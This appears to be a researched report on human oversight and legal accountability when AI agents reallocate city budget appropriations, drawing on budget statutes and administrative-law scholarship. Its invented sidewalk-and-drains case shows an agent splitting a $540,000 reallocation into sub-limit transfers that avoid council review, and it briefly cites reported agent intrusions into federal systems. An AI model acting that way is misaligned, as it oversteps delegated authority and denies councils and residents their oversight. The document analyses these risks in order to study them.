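# Accountability and human oversight when AI agents reprioritise city budgets

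## How a city budget changes during the year, and where an AI agent comes in

A city budget is both a spending plan and a legal limit. The city council votes on how much the city may spend over the coming year and on what, and staff must then stay within those sums. During the year, though, a pipe may burst, a grant may fall through, or a project may cost less than expected. Cities therefore let staff move some money from one purpose to another without going back to the council each time, and a member of staff normally decides when to do it. An AI agent, which is a program that can plan and carry out a task with little supervision, could instead work out that one purpose needs money and another can spare it, and make the move itself. This raises questions of oversight, meaning how people can keep control of such moves, and of accountability, meaning who must explain and justify them afterwards.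 Almost nobody has written about this exact case, so the useful evidence comes from related areas such as local budget law, research on people who supervise machines, and earlier attempts to automate government.

### The budget year and the people in it

In the United States a city's financial year often begins on 1 July, though some cities use 1 January or 1 October. Work on the budget starts months earlier, when departments send in their requests. Either an elected mayor or a city manager, a professional the council hires, trims the requests to fit the expected revenue and sends the council a proposed budget. State law usually requires a public hearing, where residents can object before the budget is final. The council then makes any changes it wants and adopts the budget by a vote.

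That vote creates appropriations. An appropriation is the council's legal permission to spend up to a stated sum on a stated purpose. A department with a $1 million appropriation can run up bills of up to that amount, but the appropriation itself moves no cash. A budget item, or line item, is one named purpose with its own sum, such as sidewalk repair. Items sit inside funds, which are separate sets of accounts for money that has its own source and often its own restrictions. For example, water charges commonly go into a water fund that can pay only for the water system. The general fund holds the money with the fewest restrictions.

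An archived version of the city code of Portland, Oregon, shows how tightly a city can control its spending and even short loans between its own funds. Spending from the city's vehicle fund must follow the council's appropriations. The general fund may make interest-free loans to the vehicle fund to cover temporary shortfalls, but one official, the Commissioner of Finance and Administration, must first approve each loan in writing, and the vehicle fund must repay it within the same fiscal year.

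A city's budget keeps changing after the council adopts it. The smallest change is a transfer (a "virement" in Britain), which moves money from one budget item to another. State law and the council's rules determine how much staff may transfer on their own, and a dollar limit on each transfer is common. A formal amendment is a larger change, in which the council votes to raise, cut or redirect an appropriation, usually at a public meeting. Many budgets also include a contingency, which is money the council sets aside for unexpected costs such as a hard winter or a lawsuit. Often only the council can release it.

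The council decides what the money is for and how much goes to each purpose. The manager or mayor runs the departments and, within the limits the council sets, chooses between lawful uses of the money, a power known as fiscal discretion. The finance officer, whose title may be finance director or comptroller, controls and certifies the spending. He or she keeps the ledger, the official record of what each budget item holds, and confirms before the city signs a contract that the item has enough uncommitted money to pay for it. Auditors check afterwards whether the spending followed the budget and the rules, and they report to the council or the public, sometimes long after the year has closed. The timing of these checks matters a good deal when a program that runs at night moves the money, because the finance officer is closest to that moment and the auditor is furthest from it.

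### Agents, and runs that nobody asked for

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using other systems, without a person directing each step, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The agent is built on an AI model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text and other data. In the trade magazine StateTech's article *Agentic AI Turns Government Workflows Into Autonomous, Governed Systems* (2026), the engineer Arpita Soni explained that the software divides a goal into smaller tasks, puts them in order and works out what each one needs. Chris Hein of Google's public-sector business listed in the same article what an agent adds to earlier language models, chiefly memory and the ability to use tools. For a finance office, a tool might be a query to the ledger, a form in the purchasing system or an email account.

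Monica Cook gave finance staff a shorter definition in *Embracing AI in the Budget & Finance Office*. Cook wrote on a slide that agentic AI "goes from prompt to process", and gave the examples of routing an invoice, launching a work order and responding to a routine request. Cook works for OpenGov, which sells budgeting software to governments.

That definition still begins with a prompt. Without one, something else has to start the run. It can be a schedule, such as two o'clock every Monday morning. It can be a data feed, where new information from another system starts the agent. Government Technology reported that San José, California, uses AI to identify road hazards and potholes. That work concerned roads, not the budget, but a stream of such detections could in principle start a budget agent as easily as a repair crew. The trigger can also be a threshold, such as a budget item having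 used less than 30% of its money by the middle of the year.

Accounting systems used triggers like these, such as low-balance alerts, long before anyone spoke of agents. A conventional alert follows a written rule, so anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will do. After a trigger, an agent puts together its steps anew on each run, often from a goal in ordinary language, so the person who switched it on cannot list in advance the transfers it will make.

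"Without a human prompt" therefore means that nobody asked for this particular run. A person still chose the trigger, wrote the goal and gave the agent its logins, possibly a year earlier and possibly just before leaving for another job.

### Ranking, recommending, posting, committing

A sentence like "the AI reprioritised the budget" can describe four quite different acts, and the law gives them different weight.

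The lightest way to reprioritise a budget is to rank its items by need or importance, which moves no money and changes nobody's authority to spend. Cities already do this by hand in priority-based budgeting, where they score programmes against the city's stated goals and fund the higher-scoring ones first. Shayne Kavanagh of the Government Finance Officers Association, a professional body, made the case for it in Mayors Innovation Project's *Resilience as Strategy* (2026). Under the usual method, which adds about 2% to last year's figures, department heads inflate their requests or spend money just to avoid losing it, and Kavanagh wants cities to stop rewarding that. One mayor in the audience worried that staff in a department near the bottom of the list would feel undervalued. The worry is fair, and it suggests that a ranking can affect people inside city hall even if it has no legal force.

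An agent that recommends a transfer goes one step further and names a sum, a source and a destination. Soni's description of budget work is of this kind: when money is tight, the agent's analysis of spending helps project teams to see which resources they can shuffle. A person still has to say yes. (Whether people who face a steady run of software recommendations ever say no is a matter for experiments.)

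Posting a transfer changes the ledger. The balance for sidewalks falls and the balance for storm drains rises, so the drains manager can order more work and the sidewalks manager less. This is the first act that changes what anyone may do with public money, so it is the first for which the agent's operator needs legal authority. It is also easy to undo with an opposite entry, provided nobody has used the money in the meantime.

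Once the city signs a contract or issues a purchase order, it can no longer undo a budget change just by correcting the ledger. Accountants call this money encumbered, meaning the city has committed it but not yet paid it out. A paving or drainage company now has a claim against the city. The city can pay for the work, negotiate its way out of the contract or risk a lawsuit.

In most city halls, meetings, emails and signatures come between a ranking and a contract, and much of what people call oversight happens during them, partly by accident. An agent with logins to both the ledger and the purchasing system could carry out all four acts in a few minutes. Whether a claim about an AI "managing" a budget is worrying depends on which of these acts it involves, and most such claims concern the first two.

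### What cities do with AI in late 2026

City staff mostly use generative AI, which produces text or images, to help them write. The National League of Cities' *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026) lists drafting, research and summaries as current uses. Cook's longer list for finance offices includes similar tasks, such as comparisons of budget with actual spending, requests for proposals, plain-language budget narratives, spreadsheet formulas and audit checklists. Neil Kleiman, a public policy professor at Northeastern University, described an example from the small city of Murray, Utah, at Brookings' *15th Annual Municipal Finance Conference* (2026). The city recorder urgently needed a contract for a 70-foot artificial Christmas tree. She asked the city manager for permission to use AI, and had a first draft of the tender by the next afternoon.

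Most figures on how many budget offices use AI come from companies with something to sell. In Euna Solutions' *State of Public Budgeting 2026 Report* (2026), half of the survey respondents reported no AI use in budgeting. Among larger teams, 59% used generative AI tools, compared with 17% of teams of three or fewer. Euna sells software and has an interest in making readers feel behind, so the high share of non-users deserves some suspicion, but the gap between large and small teams is too wide for that interest to explain. The results also fit with Euna's findings on older methods. Thirty percent of respondents did no formal scenario planning, and two thirds of those who did relied on spreadsheets, which leaves them some way from letting an agent manage their ledgers.

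AI use looks much the same among government employees in general. In a MissionSquare Research Institute survey of 2,000 state and local employees, 46% said they currently use AI tools and 17% said they use them daily. The figures appeared in a sponsored article published by ICMA, the association of city and county managers. Guidehouse (2025), a consultancy, worked with the accountants' association AGA to survey more than 100 government finance executives, and described them as interested but cautious.

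Few cities have the staff or rules to match their interest in AI. According to Jordan (2026), in *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, 96% of mayors report an interest in AI, but only 10% have assigned anyone to work on it, and 9% of local governments have a formal AI policy for their own operations. Among local technology leaders, 38% say their organisations are not ready to use AI safely and effectively. At the Brookings conference in July, Kleiman said that states are "all in" and cities are "almost nowhere", referring to institutions such as state AI officers, whose equivalent most cities lack, and the training that states give their whole workforce. Even in a city without these, many budget analysts could already be putting spreadsheets into a chatbot.

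Kansas City, Missouri, is further along and shows how agents are likely to arrive. Andrew Ngui, who spoke for the city on the same Brookings panel, described a budget process that starts from the city's strategy and ranks spending by priority, on top of a two-year effort to make data consistent across departments. Separately, a five-minute conversation about building a small agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant led to one agent, then three, and then a course in which staff learn to make their own. Ngui did not connect these agents to the budget process, and nothing in the account suggests that any of them works with the city's ledger. But a city with a machine-readable list of priorities and staff who build their own agents has most of what it needs to use an agent in budgeting.

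The sources cited here don't identify any city where an AI agent makes budget transfers, although vendors and consultants write as if such agents already existed. In *The Future of Finance for Government* (2026), KPMG promises "rolling, prescriptive budgeting" that guides decisions in real time. Another KPMG brochure describes finance agents that monitor, analyse and act with an autonomy like that of skilled human overseers. KPMG names no city for either claim. Cook's product list is more informative, because a company selling an agent that makes transfers would presumably list it. The budgeting features listed are search, an assistant, automatic budget books, narratives written from charts, and a digest of residents' comments. The only agent-like finance feature scans invoices. *The Agentic City* (2026), published by Data-Smart City Solutions, Harvard's programme on city innovation, describes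 more ambitious agents that guide residents through permits and route service requests between departments, but it doesn't mention budget transfers.

None of these surveys, transcripts, product lists and press accounts describes an AI agent that moved budget money without a prompt. This is far from proof that it has never happened, because a transfer is a bookkeeping entry, and a city that let software post a few would have no particular reason to announce it, although the vendor would. Most likely, unprompted transfers are rare or absent for now, and the obstacles are permission and habit more than technology.

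### Signs of caution

Some of the people closest to municipal finance want humans to keep the final say. In *AI can accelerate municipal finance. It cannot own the numbers*, Widigan (2026) wrote that AI can work overnight and take on administrative volume but "cannot sit at the council table". Cook, who has software to sell, nonetheless told finance staff that no public-sector AI system should operate without final human validation. Kleiman warned the Brookings audience against judging AI by speed or cost per transaction, because a city that does so will end up automating bad decisions. Amanda Renteria of the non-profit Code for America gave the example that throwing everyone off food assistance would be extremely efficient.

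Slow procurement also acts as a kind of caution, although nobody designed it that way. Ryan Minnick of the Federation of Tax Administrators told the Brookings conference that a government pilot typically takes 12 to 14 months to reach full use, and he counted eight to ten new frontier models in roughly the month before the panel. By the time a city has finished testing an agent, the underlying model may have changed several times, so a finance officer's approval may rest on tests of different software.

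Elected councils have begun to scrutinise AI, for reasons that have little to do with budgets. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, which the city considers the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). It lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all due to send representatives, and former employees of AI companies were due to speak as whistleblowers. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, noted that the hearing followed a string of incidents in which AI agents had broken into systems without authorisation, including those of several federal agencies. An agent that posts budget transfers would not need to break in, because the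 city would have given it a login.

Portland City Council President Jamie Dunphy wants a pause of about a year on new AI software for the city, according to OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026). The city also could not renew its current AI pilots unless the council granted a specific exemption. The pause would not cover tools that the city deems low-risk, such as cybersecurity defences and email sorting. Dunphy presented the pause as time for the city to "get our house in order". The city does have work to do, as it has yet to hire a director for the data and privacy office that the council created in 2025. The proposal was on the council's agenda for 2 December, and the item took about 55 minutes, by the timings in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026).

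Portland already had rules for AI tools. A city spokesperson told OPB that every new tool goes through a review, which is stricter for riskier tools. Dunphy complained that bureaus do not apply the rules consistently. In one case, the city had allowed other bureaus to use Copilot since April but had expressly forbidden it to the police bureau, and the newspaper Street Roots found that the police were planning to use it anyway. Oversight of a budget agent would have the same weakness, because a finance officer can police only the agents that departments disclose.

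Royal (2026), in *Cities taking cautious stance on AI, panelists say*, attributed city governments' general wariness of AI to the public's mixed feelings about it. Chu (2026), in *Between Hype and Reality*, written with Alicia Rouault, argued that local governments are putting AI to work, but that their progress is limited by the strength of their workforce and operations. Both explanations could be true, but neither would delay agents indefinitely, because public feeling can shift and cities can fix their data, as Kansas City has spent two years doing.

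### An invented case: sidewalks and storm drains

This example is invented because there is no documented transfer to follow. A city council appropriates $1.2 million for sidewalk repair. Storm drains have a separate budget item in the same fund, so restrictions on the source of the money don't prevent a transfer between the two. The council lets staff move up to $50,000 per transfer without another vote, and its rule doesn't address the total moved across transfers.

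The public works department sets up an AI agent and lets it post transfers under the staff's authority. Each Monday the agent reads the past week's reports of blocked drains and compares the budget items for sidewalks and drains. During a wet autumn, it moves $45,000 from sidewalks to drains on each of twelve consecutive Mondays, without anyone prompting it. The finance system lets each transfer through because it is below the $50,000 limit.

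After twelve weeks, the agent has moved 12 × $45,000 = $540,000 from sidewalks to drains. That is 45% of the sidewalk money, and $660,000 remains. A single transfer of $540,000 would have been more than ten times the limit and would have needed a public vote, where residents with broken sidewalks could have objected. Because each transfer complied with the rule, the council was never asked. The drains may have needed the money more, and the council might have agreed. But the agent could have continued to 26 transfers without exceeding the $50,000 limit on any of them, which would have moved $1.17 million and left $30,000 for the city's sidewalks.

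## When a council may let staff move money

Every transfer in the sidewalk example obeyed the council's $50,000 rule, but that matters only if the council had the power to make the rule. Such a limit also delegates authority, because it lets staff make small transfers that would otherwise need a council vote. A North Carolina statute lets councils do this. South Carolina's Attorney General thinks school boards may not do it at all. English councils can delegate almost anything to their officers. The same twelve transfers could therefore be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, whether a person or a program made them.

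### Judgment and mechanical tasks

American courts generally hold that when a statute gives a local body a discretionary power, meaning one that calls for judgment, the body must use that power itself unless a statute lets it pass the power on, which lawyers call subdelegation. The body may, however, give its staff ministerial tasks, in which the law and the facts leave nothing to decide. For example, deciding whether sidewalks can spare $45,000 for storm drains is discretionary, but entering the transfer in the ledger after the council votes for it is ministerial.

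The Minnesota Supreme Court applied this rule as early as 1886 in *Minneapolis Gas Light Co. v. City of Minneapolis*, which concerned how much street lighting the city should have. The court compared that decision to issuing liquor licences, a power that a city council cannot delegate, even in part. Some cities have since written the distinction into their codes. In Greendale, Indiana, the code lets an official delegate a purely ministerial power to a deputy, but the official remains responsible for its proper and timely performance. But nobody may handle city funds without either express legal authority or a bond, which is a form of insurance against loss or theft.

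The source of the rule is harder to identify. In 1960 the Missouri Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let a St. Louis parking meter commission set fees, because a legislative body "cannot delegate its authority". In *Local Legislatures and Delegation*, the law professors Schleicher and Hills (2024) pointed out that the city had power over parking meters only because the state legislature, also a legislative body, had delegated it. They found nothing in the text of any state constitution that limits delegation by a city council. They argue that judges created the rule as a presumption about how to read statutes, and that a state legislature can override it explicitly. Several courts already treat it that way. The Washington Supreme Court, for example, held in 1992 that a municipal body may not delegate its legislative power "absent specific statutory authorization". A city lawyer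 who wants to know whether staff may move money should therefore first look for a statute on transfers.

Many cities have a home-rule charter, a kind of local constitution, and some states presume that these cities may organise their own decision-making. In those states, a charter clause on transfers might provide the authority that would otherwise have to come from a statute. Some courts also require standards for how the delegated power is used. In 1959 a Kentucky court struck down an ordinance that required the mayor's approval for a location but gave the mayor no standards for deciding. The $50,000 rule in the sidewalk example has the same gap, since it limits the size of a transfer but doesn't specify what would justify one.

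Schleicher and Hills want courts to drop the rule altogether. Most city councils lack competing parties, so each member tends to protect his or her own district, and the council struggles to make choices that help the city as a whole but hurt a few neighbourhoods. A mayor or city manager answers for the whole city and can make those choices more easily. Moving money from one neighbourhood's sidewalks to drains elsewhere seems to be such a choice. But the argument relies on voters knowing roughly what the executive stands for, and few voters will ever hear of a $45,000 ledger entry. The argument therefore supports letting a mayor make one large, public reallocation more than it supports letting staff make a dozen small ones.

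*Local Legislatures and Delegation* covers budgets mostly in passing, and its cases concern matters such as parking fees, police discipline, zoning and public health. Budgets are no more central to *Localist Administrative Law* (Davidson, 2017), the article that did most to open up the field. Davidson argued that scholars of administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions, had looked almost exclusively at federal agencies. The article opens with New York City's rule on sugary drinks, and its two doctrinal examples are how far courts should defer to local agencies and delegation, which gets about two pages. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Local Lens on Administrative Law* (2021), Maria Ponomarenko of the University of Minnesota later made a similar complaint that basic questions about the oversight of local administration remain unaddressed. Statutes, and officials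 who had to answer a practical question, offer more useful guidance on budget transfers than this scholarship does.

### South Carolina: no transfers without the board

Rebecca Blackburn Hines, who chaired the board of Lexington-Richland School District Five in South Carolina, asked the state's attorney general whether a school board must approve mid-year transfers and, if not, what limits apply. The district's policy let staff transfer up to $10,000 without a board vote. The board was considering a policy that would let them transfer unlimited amounts within the same accounts or functions and up to $250,000 between them.

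In an opinion of 6 May 2024, the South Carolina Attorney General concluded that the board could not let employees make transfers without its approval. That conclusion applies to both the existing $10,000 policy and the $250,000 proposal, because the Attorney General objected to the delegation itself, whatever the amount.

One of the opinion's two grounds is discretion. State law gives a school board the "management and control" of its district, and the Attorney General took this to include creating and maintaining the budget. That work calls for judgment, and no statute lets the board delegate it. The board may still give employees "administrative and ministerial duties", but in an older case, *Jewell Belting Co. v. Village*, the court listed administrative functions among those that a local body must keep for itself. Because the term has been used both ways, whether a task needs judgment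 matters more than whether it is called administrative.

The Attorney General's other ground was the public hearing requirement. Before a South Carolina school district adopts its budget, it must hold a hearing and advertise it in a newspaper at least 15 days ahead, in a notice at least two columns wide with a bold headline. The Attorney General inferred that the legislature wanted budgeting to happen in public, and that letting employees later "reorganize the budget outside the view of the public" would defeat this purpose. This objection would apply even if the employees' judgment were excellent. However, the Attorney General called only for formal action by the board before each transfer, not for a new hearing.

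Opinions like this one can persuade a court but do not bind it, as Ezel's *Can South Carolina school staff move budget money mid-year without board approval?* (2024) notes. A court might hesitate to follow this one because, for the rule against subdelegation, the Attorney General cited the office's own opinions from 1979, 1985 and 2005, but no court decision. The Attorney General also warns at one point only that a court "could" view staff transfers as an unauthorised delegation, but concludes more firmly that the board may not permit them.

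The opinion also does not settle the matter for cities, or even for every school district in the state. The Attorney General found no local law on transfers for District Five, but the Charleston County district's local law has a provision on them. Counties have their own statute, which allows transfers that the county council approves. In 2006, the Attorney General read that statute to require an ordinance, a formal local law. A South Carolina city would have to start with the statutes that govern cities.

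### North Carolina: one official, one fund and a report

North Carolina has the same rule against subdelegation but reaches the opposite result because its legislature wrote an exception. As Kara Millonzi explained in the UNC School of Government's *The Who, When, and How of Budget Amendments and Budget Adjustments*, a governing board may not delegate a responsibility that a statute assigns to it unless the statute expressly allows this. Normally, then, only the board can amend the budget.

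The exception is in section 159-15 of North Carolina's General Statutes (G.S. 159-15). The current text, in the General Assembly's *Amendments to the budget ordinance*, allows a board to let its budget officer move money between appropriations within the same fund. The board may set whatever limits and procedures it likes. Each transfer must be reported at the board's next regular meeting and entered in the minutes.

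The board may give this power only to the budget officer. In a city with a manager, the manager must hold that post. Other cities may choose any municipal officer or employee, including a mayor who agrees to serve. The board can set a dollar cap, confine transfers to certain departments or require further approvals. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *The budget ordinance; form, adoption, limitations, tax levy, filing*, it can also let the budget officer approve spending from the contingency, with the same duty to report. The contingency may not exceed 5% of the other appropriations in its fund, except for certain public assistance programmes.

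Some money has tighter restrictions. When a city borrows from investors by issuing bonds, it may only spend the money on the bonds' purpose, use it to repay debt, or save it for a purpose consistent with the bonds. A utility fund generally can't support another fund until it has covered its own operating, capital and debt costs. If the sidewalk money had come from bonds issued for sidewalks, moving it to drains would have been unlawful no matter who approved it.

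North Carolina's law also weakens the hearing argument from South Carolina, at least as a general principle. Local governments in North Carolina must also hold a public hearing before they adopt a budget, according to the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *The Local Government Budget and Fiscal Control Act* (2017). The legislature evidently saw no conflict between that hearing and later transfers by an official who reports them. School boards are an even closer comparison. Under a separate statute of the North Carolina General Assembly, a school board may authorise its superintendent to transfer money between appropriations within a fund, so it can do much of what District Five's board wanted to do.

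All of this applies to transfers between appropriations, which in North Carolina are broader than line items. Boards must appropriate by department, function or project, not by line item. After the board adopts the budget, staff divide each appropriation into line items for daily use, but those divisions aren't legally binding. Moving money between two lines inside one department is a "budget adjustment", which state law doesn't regulate. Millonzi advises local governments to write their own policies on who may make adjustments and who must approve them. Staff sometimes make an adjustment only because the finance software won't accept a purchase order when its line is short of money, even though the department has plenty.

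A council's control over staff therefore depends partly on how finely it divides the budget. If it votes one sum for the whole public works department, it leaves the split between sidewalks and drains to staff. G.S. 159-15, including its duty to report, then does not apply to that split.

### England: delegation as the normal arrangement

Under English law, section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to arrange for an officer (a member of its paid staff) to carry out any of its functions unless legislation provides otherwise. It may also delegate to a committee, a sub-committee or another local authority. The council can still exercise a power it has delegated. As the section stood in June 2012, only the full council could levy a rate (a local property tax).

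Maldon District Council's *Responsibility and Functions* notes that a council may not use section 101 to delegate to an individual councillor. An unelected director can therefore hold a power that a single councillor cannot. In councils with a cabinet or an elected mayor, the Local Government Act 2000 replaces parts of section 101 with separate rules for executive functions. In either kind of council, the limits on money transfers by staff appear in the council's own rules.

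Hartlepool Borough Council's *Constitution Part 4* lets the chief executive and directors approve transfers of day-to-day spending up to £100,000, and up to £200,000 in total over the financial year. Transfers above these limits, and transfers of any size between directorates (the council's main departments), need formal approval from the council.

Tower Hamlets Council, in London, has higher limits and more steps. A director can approve a transfer below £250,000, but must report it to the cabinet afterwards if it exceeds £100,000. The cabinet decides on transfers between £250,000 and £1 million, and the full council decides on anything larger. Smaller transfers for the same budget head, project or similar purpose also need the full council's approval if they add up to more than £1 million over three months.

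Both councils set cumulative limits, evidently because their drafters foresaw that someone might split a large transfer into small ones. Whether weekly transfers would exceed those limits depends on how much they add up to.

### Whether a formula removes the judgment

If no statute lets a council delegate budget changes to staff, it might try to avoid the rule against subdelegation by voting for a formula. The council would make the policy choice once, and staff would only do the calculations. Congress tried something similar with the federal budget in 1985, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) shows how much judgment such calculations can still require.

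The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in the last. If the deficit was projected to exceed the maximum by more than a set amount, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes, with some priority programmes exempt. The directors of two budget offices, one serving the President and one serving Congress, each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts programme by programme. They sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit agency, who reviewed it and reported his own conclusions. The President then had to order exactly the cuts in the Comptroller General's report. Congress had a short period to avoid them by passing its own cuts.

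Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, held that the law gave the Comptroller General executive work. He had to exercise judgment about the facts, because the cuts depended on estimates of future revenue and spending, and he had to interpret the law to work out which calculations it required. The Court therefore rejected the argument by the law's defenders that his duties were "essentially ministerial and mechanical". Because Congress could remove him from office by a joint resolution, he could not constitutionally do executive work. Justices Stevens and Marshall agreed that the arrangement was invalid, but because they saw the Comptroller General as an agent of Congress whom the law required to make national policy, which Congress can do only by passing legislation. Justices White and Blackmun dissented.

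In *Bowsher*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress had delegated too much power. A lower court had rejected that challenge, finding that the law gave enough guidance to confine the official's discretion. *Bowsher* therefore doesn't support the claim that a legislature can't delegate budget decisions that need judgment.

It would also fit badly with how American cities work. The decision rests on the separation of Congress from the executive branch, but courts in many states have held that local governments need not separate their powers this way. In a city with a council and a manager, which Schleicher and Hills say is by far the most common structure, the council chooses the manager who carries out its decisions. If lawmakers could never control the official who executes their laws, a city manager could hardly run a city.

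The Court's description of the work is what carries over to cities. Suppose the council in the sidewalk example voted to move $1,500 from sidewalks to drains for every blocked drain that residents reported, up to $45,000 a week. Someone would still have to decide whether two neighbours had reported the same drain, and whether a puddle over a few leaves counts as a blockage. The council could remove most of that judgment by counting only drains that an inspector had confirmed as blocked, and by allowing one payment per drain per year. Moving the money would then be close to ministerial, and the inspector would exercise the remaining judgment. A formula is therefore a plausible way round a strict rule, but only if the council itself decides how to treat unclear cases.

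### The twelve transfers under each set of rules

The agent in the sidewalk example had no such formula. It read the reports of blocked drains, compared two budget items and chose an amount. Courts call that kind of choice discretionary when a person makes it. The twelve transfers therefore needed a valid delegation from the council to staff, regardless of any problem with using software.

Under the South Carolina Attorney General's reasoning, a school board could not have let staff make even the first $45,000 transfer. The same would apply to a city council in a state with that rule and no statute on transfers. The $50,000 limit would not change this, because the council would have had no authority to hand over.

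In North Carolina, the result would depend on how the council had appropriated the money. If sidewalks and drains were separate appropriations, each transfer would amend the budget, and only the budget officer could make it. In a city with a manager, public works staff would have no such authority to delegate to an agent. Local governments in the state also may not sign a contract that would take a department, function or project over its appropriation. Invalid transfers would not increase the drains appropriation, so a contract that relied on the extra money could also be unlawful.

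Suppose instead that the manager had made the transfers personally, under a proper authorisation from the council. If the council met every second week, it would have received six reports, each covering two transfers totalling $90,000. After the first report, it could have lowered the limit or withdrawn the authority before the other ten transfers took place. If the council had appropriated a single sum for public works, however, all twelve would have been adjustments with no legal effect. The $50,000 limit would then have been an internal rule, which the city could enforce by disciplining staff.

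Treating the dollars as pounds shows how the English limits would apply. In Hartlepool, four transfers of £45,000 would total £180,000, and a fifth would raise that to £225,000, above the £200,000 annual limit. Officers would have had to go to the council before the fifth Monday.

In Tower Hamlets, the thresholds would not have stopped the transfers. Each is too small to need a report to the cabinet, and the total of £540,000 is well below the cumulative limit of £1 million. Even if the agent had made all 26 transfers and moved £1.17 million over the year, the cumulative limit would not have applied. No three-month period has more than 14 Mondays, so the most the agent could move in one is £630,000.

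## Whether staff may hand that power to software

Once a council has validly given an official the power to move money, the official may want an AI agent to use that power. Transfer rules such as North Carolina's name an office and don't mention software, so they leave open whether this is allowed. The fullest argument that it is allowed concerns US federal agencies. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) concludes that existing law can accommodate agencies' use of machine learning, meaning programs that find their own patterns in data. The argument is careful, but it relies on features of federal law that have no equivalent in city budgeting, and on software that did less than today's agents.

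### Inspectors and budget items

Coglianese and Lehr first distinguish supportive from determinative uses of software. In supportive use, an official treats the output as one piece of information and makes an independent judgment, while in determinative use the output becomes the decision. They argue that supportive use raises almost no legal problem because it is like any other research. An agent that ranks budget items or recommends a transfer is supportive, provided the official actually judges independently, but an agent that posts the transfer is determinative.

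Coglianese and Lehr argue that even determinative use is mostly unproblematic if the law leaves the action to the agency's discretion. Their main example is inspections. The US pipeline safety agency can inspect only some of the many thousands of miles of pipe it oversees. A program could weigh hundreds of variables, predict where leaks are likely and dispatch the inspectors itself. Some agencies already pick inspection sites at random, and Coglianese and Lehr reason that if an agency may lawfully do that, it may also use a better method. Cities already do a version of this. New York has used machine learning to target building inspections, and Chicago has used algorithms for food safety.

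Moving budget money also divides a scarce resource among competing needs, but "discretionary" means different things in the two settings. Coglianese and Lehr explain in a footnote that they use it for actions that courts will not review. In the local cases on subdelegation, the word describes a power that calls for judgment, which the council must therefore exercise itself. City staff can thus be barred from making a decision because it is discretionary, with or without software, even though a federal agency could use software for a decision described the same way.

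The reasons for leaving inspections to agencies don't apply well to budget transfers either. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) explains that agencies cannot be everywhere, and that the law generally doesn't count the cost of undergoing an investigation as a harm. A budget transfer, by contrast, takes away spending authority that the council granted for a particular purpose. A council that appropriated $1.2 million for sidewalks has already chosen how to use that money, and it is hard to imagine a court letting staff undo that choice by flipping a coin.

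The inspection argument works best inside a single appropriation, where the council has already let staff decide how to divide the money between sidewalks and drains. That decision is much like choosing which street to inspect, and an agent could probably make it without special authority, subject to the city's internal rules and laws against discrimination.

### When the legislature approves the software

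Coglianese and Lehr then consider what would happen if Congress itself authorised an agency to make rules by machine learning. The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency exercise authority only if it supplies "an intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts apply this test very loosely and have accepted even an instruction to act in the public interest.

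A machine-learning program needs an objective function, which is a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. For example, the objective might be to minimise the expected number of blocked drains next winter by choosing a transfer between zero and $300,000. Coglianese and Lehr argue that if "the public interest" is clear enough for the courts, a goal this precise must be too.

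Coglianese and Lehr also address cases on giving government power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. Coglianese and Lehr argue that giving power to a program is no worse, even though it isn't human, because it optimises for the objective that officials give it, whereas private firms have interests of their own. They add that officials can reject the program's output or switch it off. They also compare the program to a measuring instrument. A federal court had allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences, because the FCC still decided which combinations of stations served the public interest.

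The comparison with measurement fits a budget agent's work when the agent counts reports of blocked drains, but not when it decides that sidewalks can do without $45,000.

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, doubted that an objective function even slightly resembles an intelligible principle. The principle is an instruction to officials, who can notice when it fits a case badly and ask what the legislature wanted, whereas a program given a number to minimise will minimise it even when the result fits the case badly.

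AI agents weaken the argument in another way. The programs of 2017 needed a mathematical objective, and Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expected that this could push legislatures to write clearer statutes. But an agent built on a language model can run on an instruction like "keep the drains clear and don't waste money", so nobody has to decide how many blocked drains are worth one broken sidewalk. A federal court might accept even that goal, given how little it requires of Congress, but a state court that insists on standards, as Kentucky's did in 1959, might not.

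A city's safest route is approval from the state legislature, which can override the bar on delegating discretion to staff. A statute that expressly let a budget officer use an agent for transfers would remove most of the doubt.

### When the statute names only an official

Coglianese and Lehr think it more likely in practice that Congress will give a power to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator" without mentioning machines, and that the official will then rely on software. They see no general bar to this. Officials already rely on thermometers and junior staff without exceeding their authority, because they either endorse what their subordinates do or can override it, and the same would be true of an algorithm.

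That reasoning assumes that an official may rely on subordinates the statute doesn't mention. Local law often presumes the opposite, and North Carolina's exception covers only the budget officer. The agent is a tool if that officer reads and approves each proposed transfer, but if it posts transfers under the officer's login without review, a court could reasonably conclude that the budget officer isn't the one amending the budget.

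Much depends on whether officials must approve the software's decisions or need only be able to override them. Coglianese and Lehr conceded that officials may be unable to watch a fast system in real time, but thought the ability to disable or change it afterwards would usually be enough. In a city budget, officials can override a decision only until the drains department commits the money, which might take weeks, or a few minutes if the agent can also issue purchase orders.

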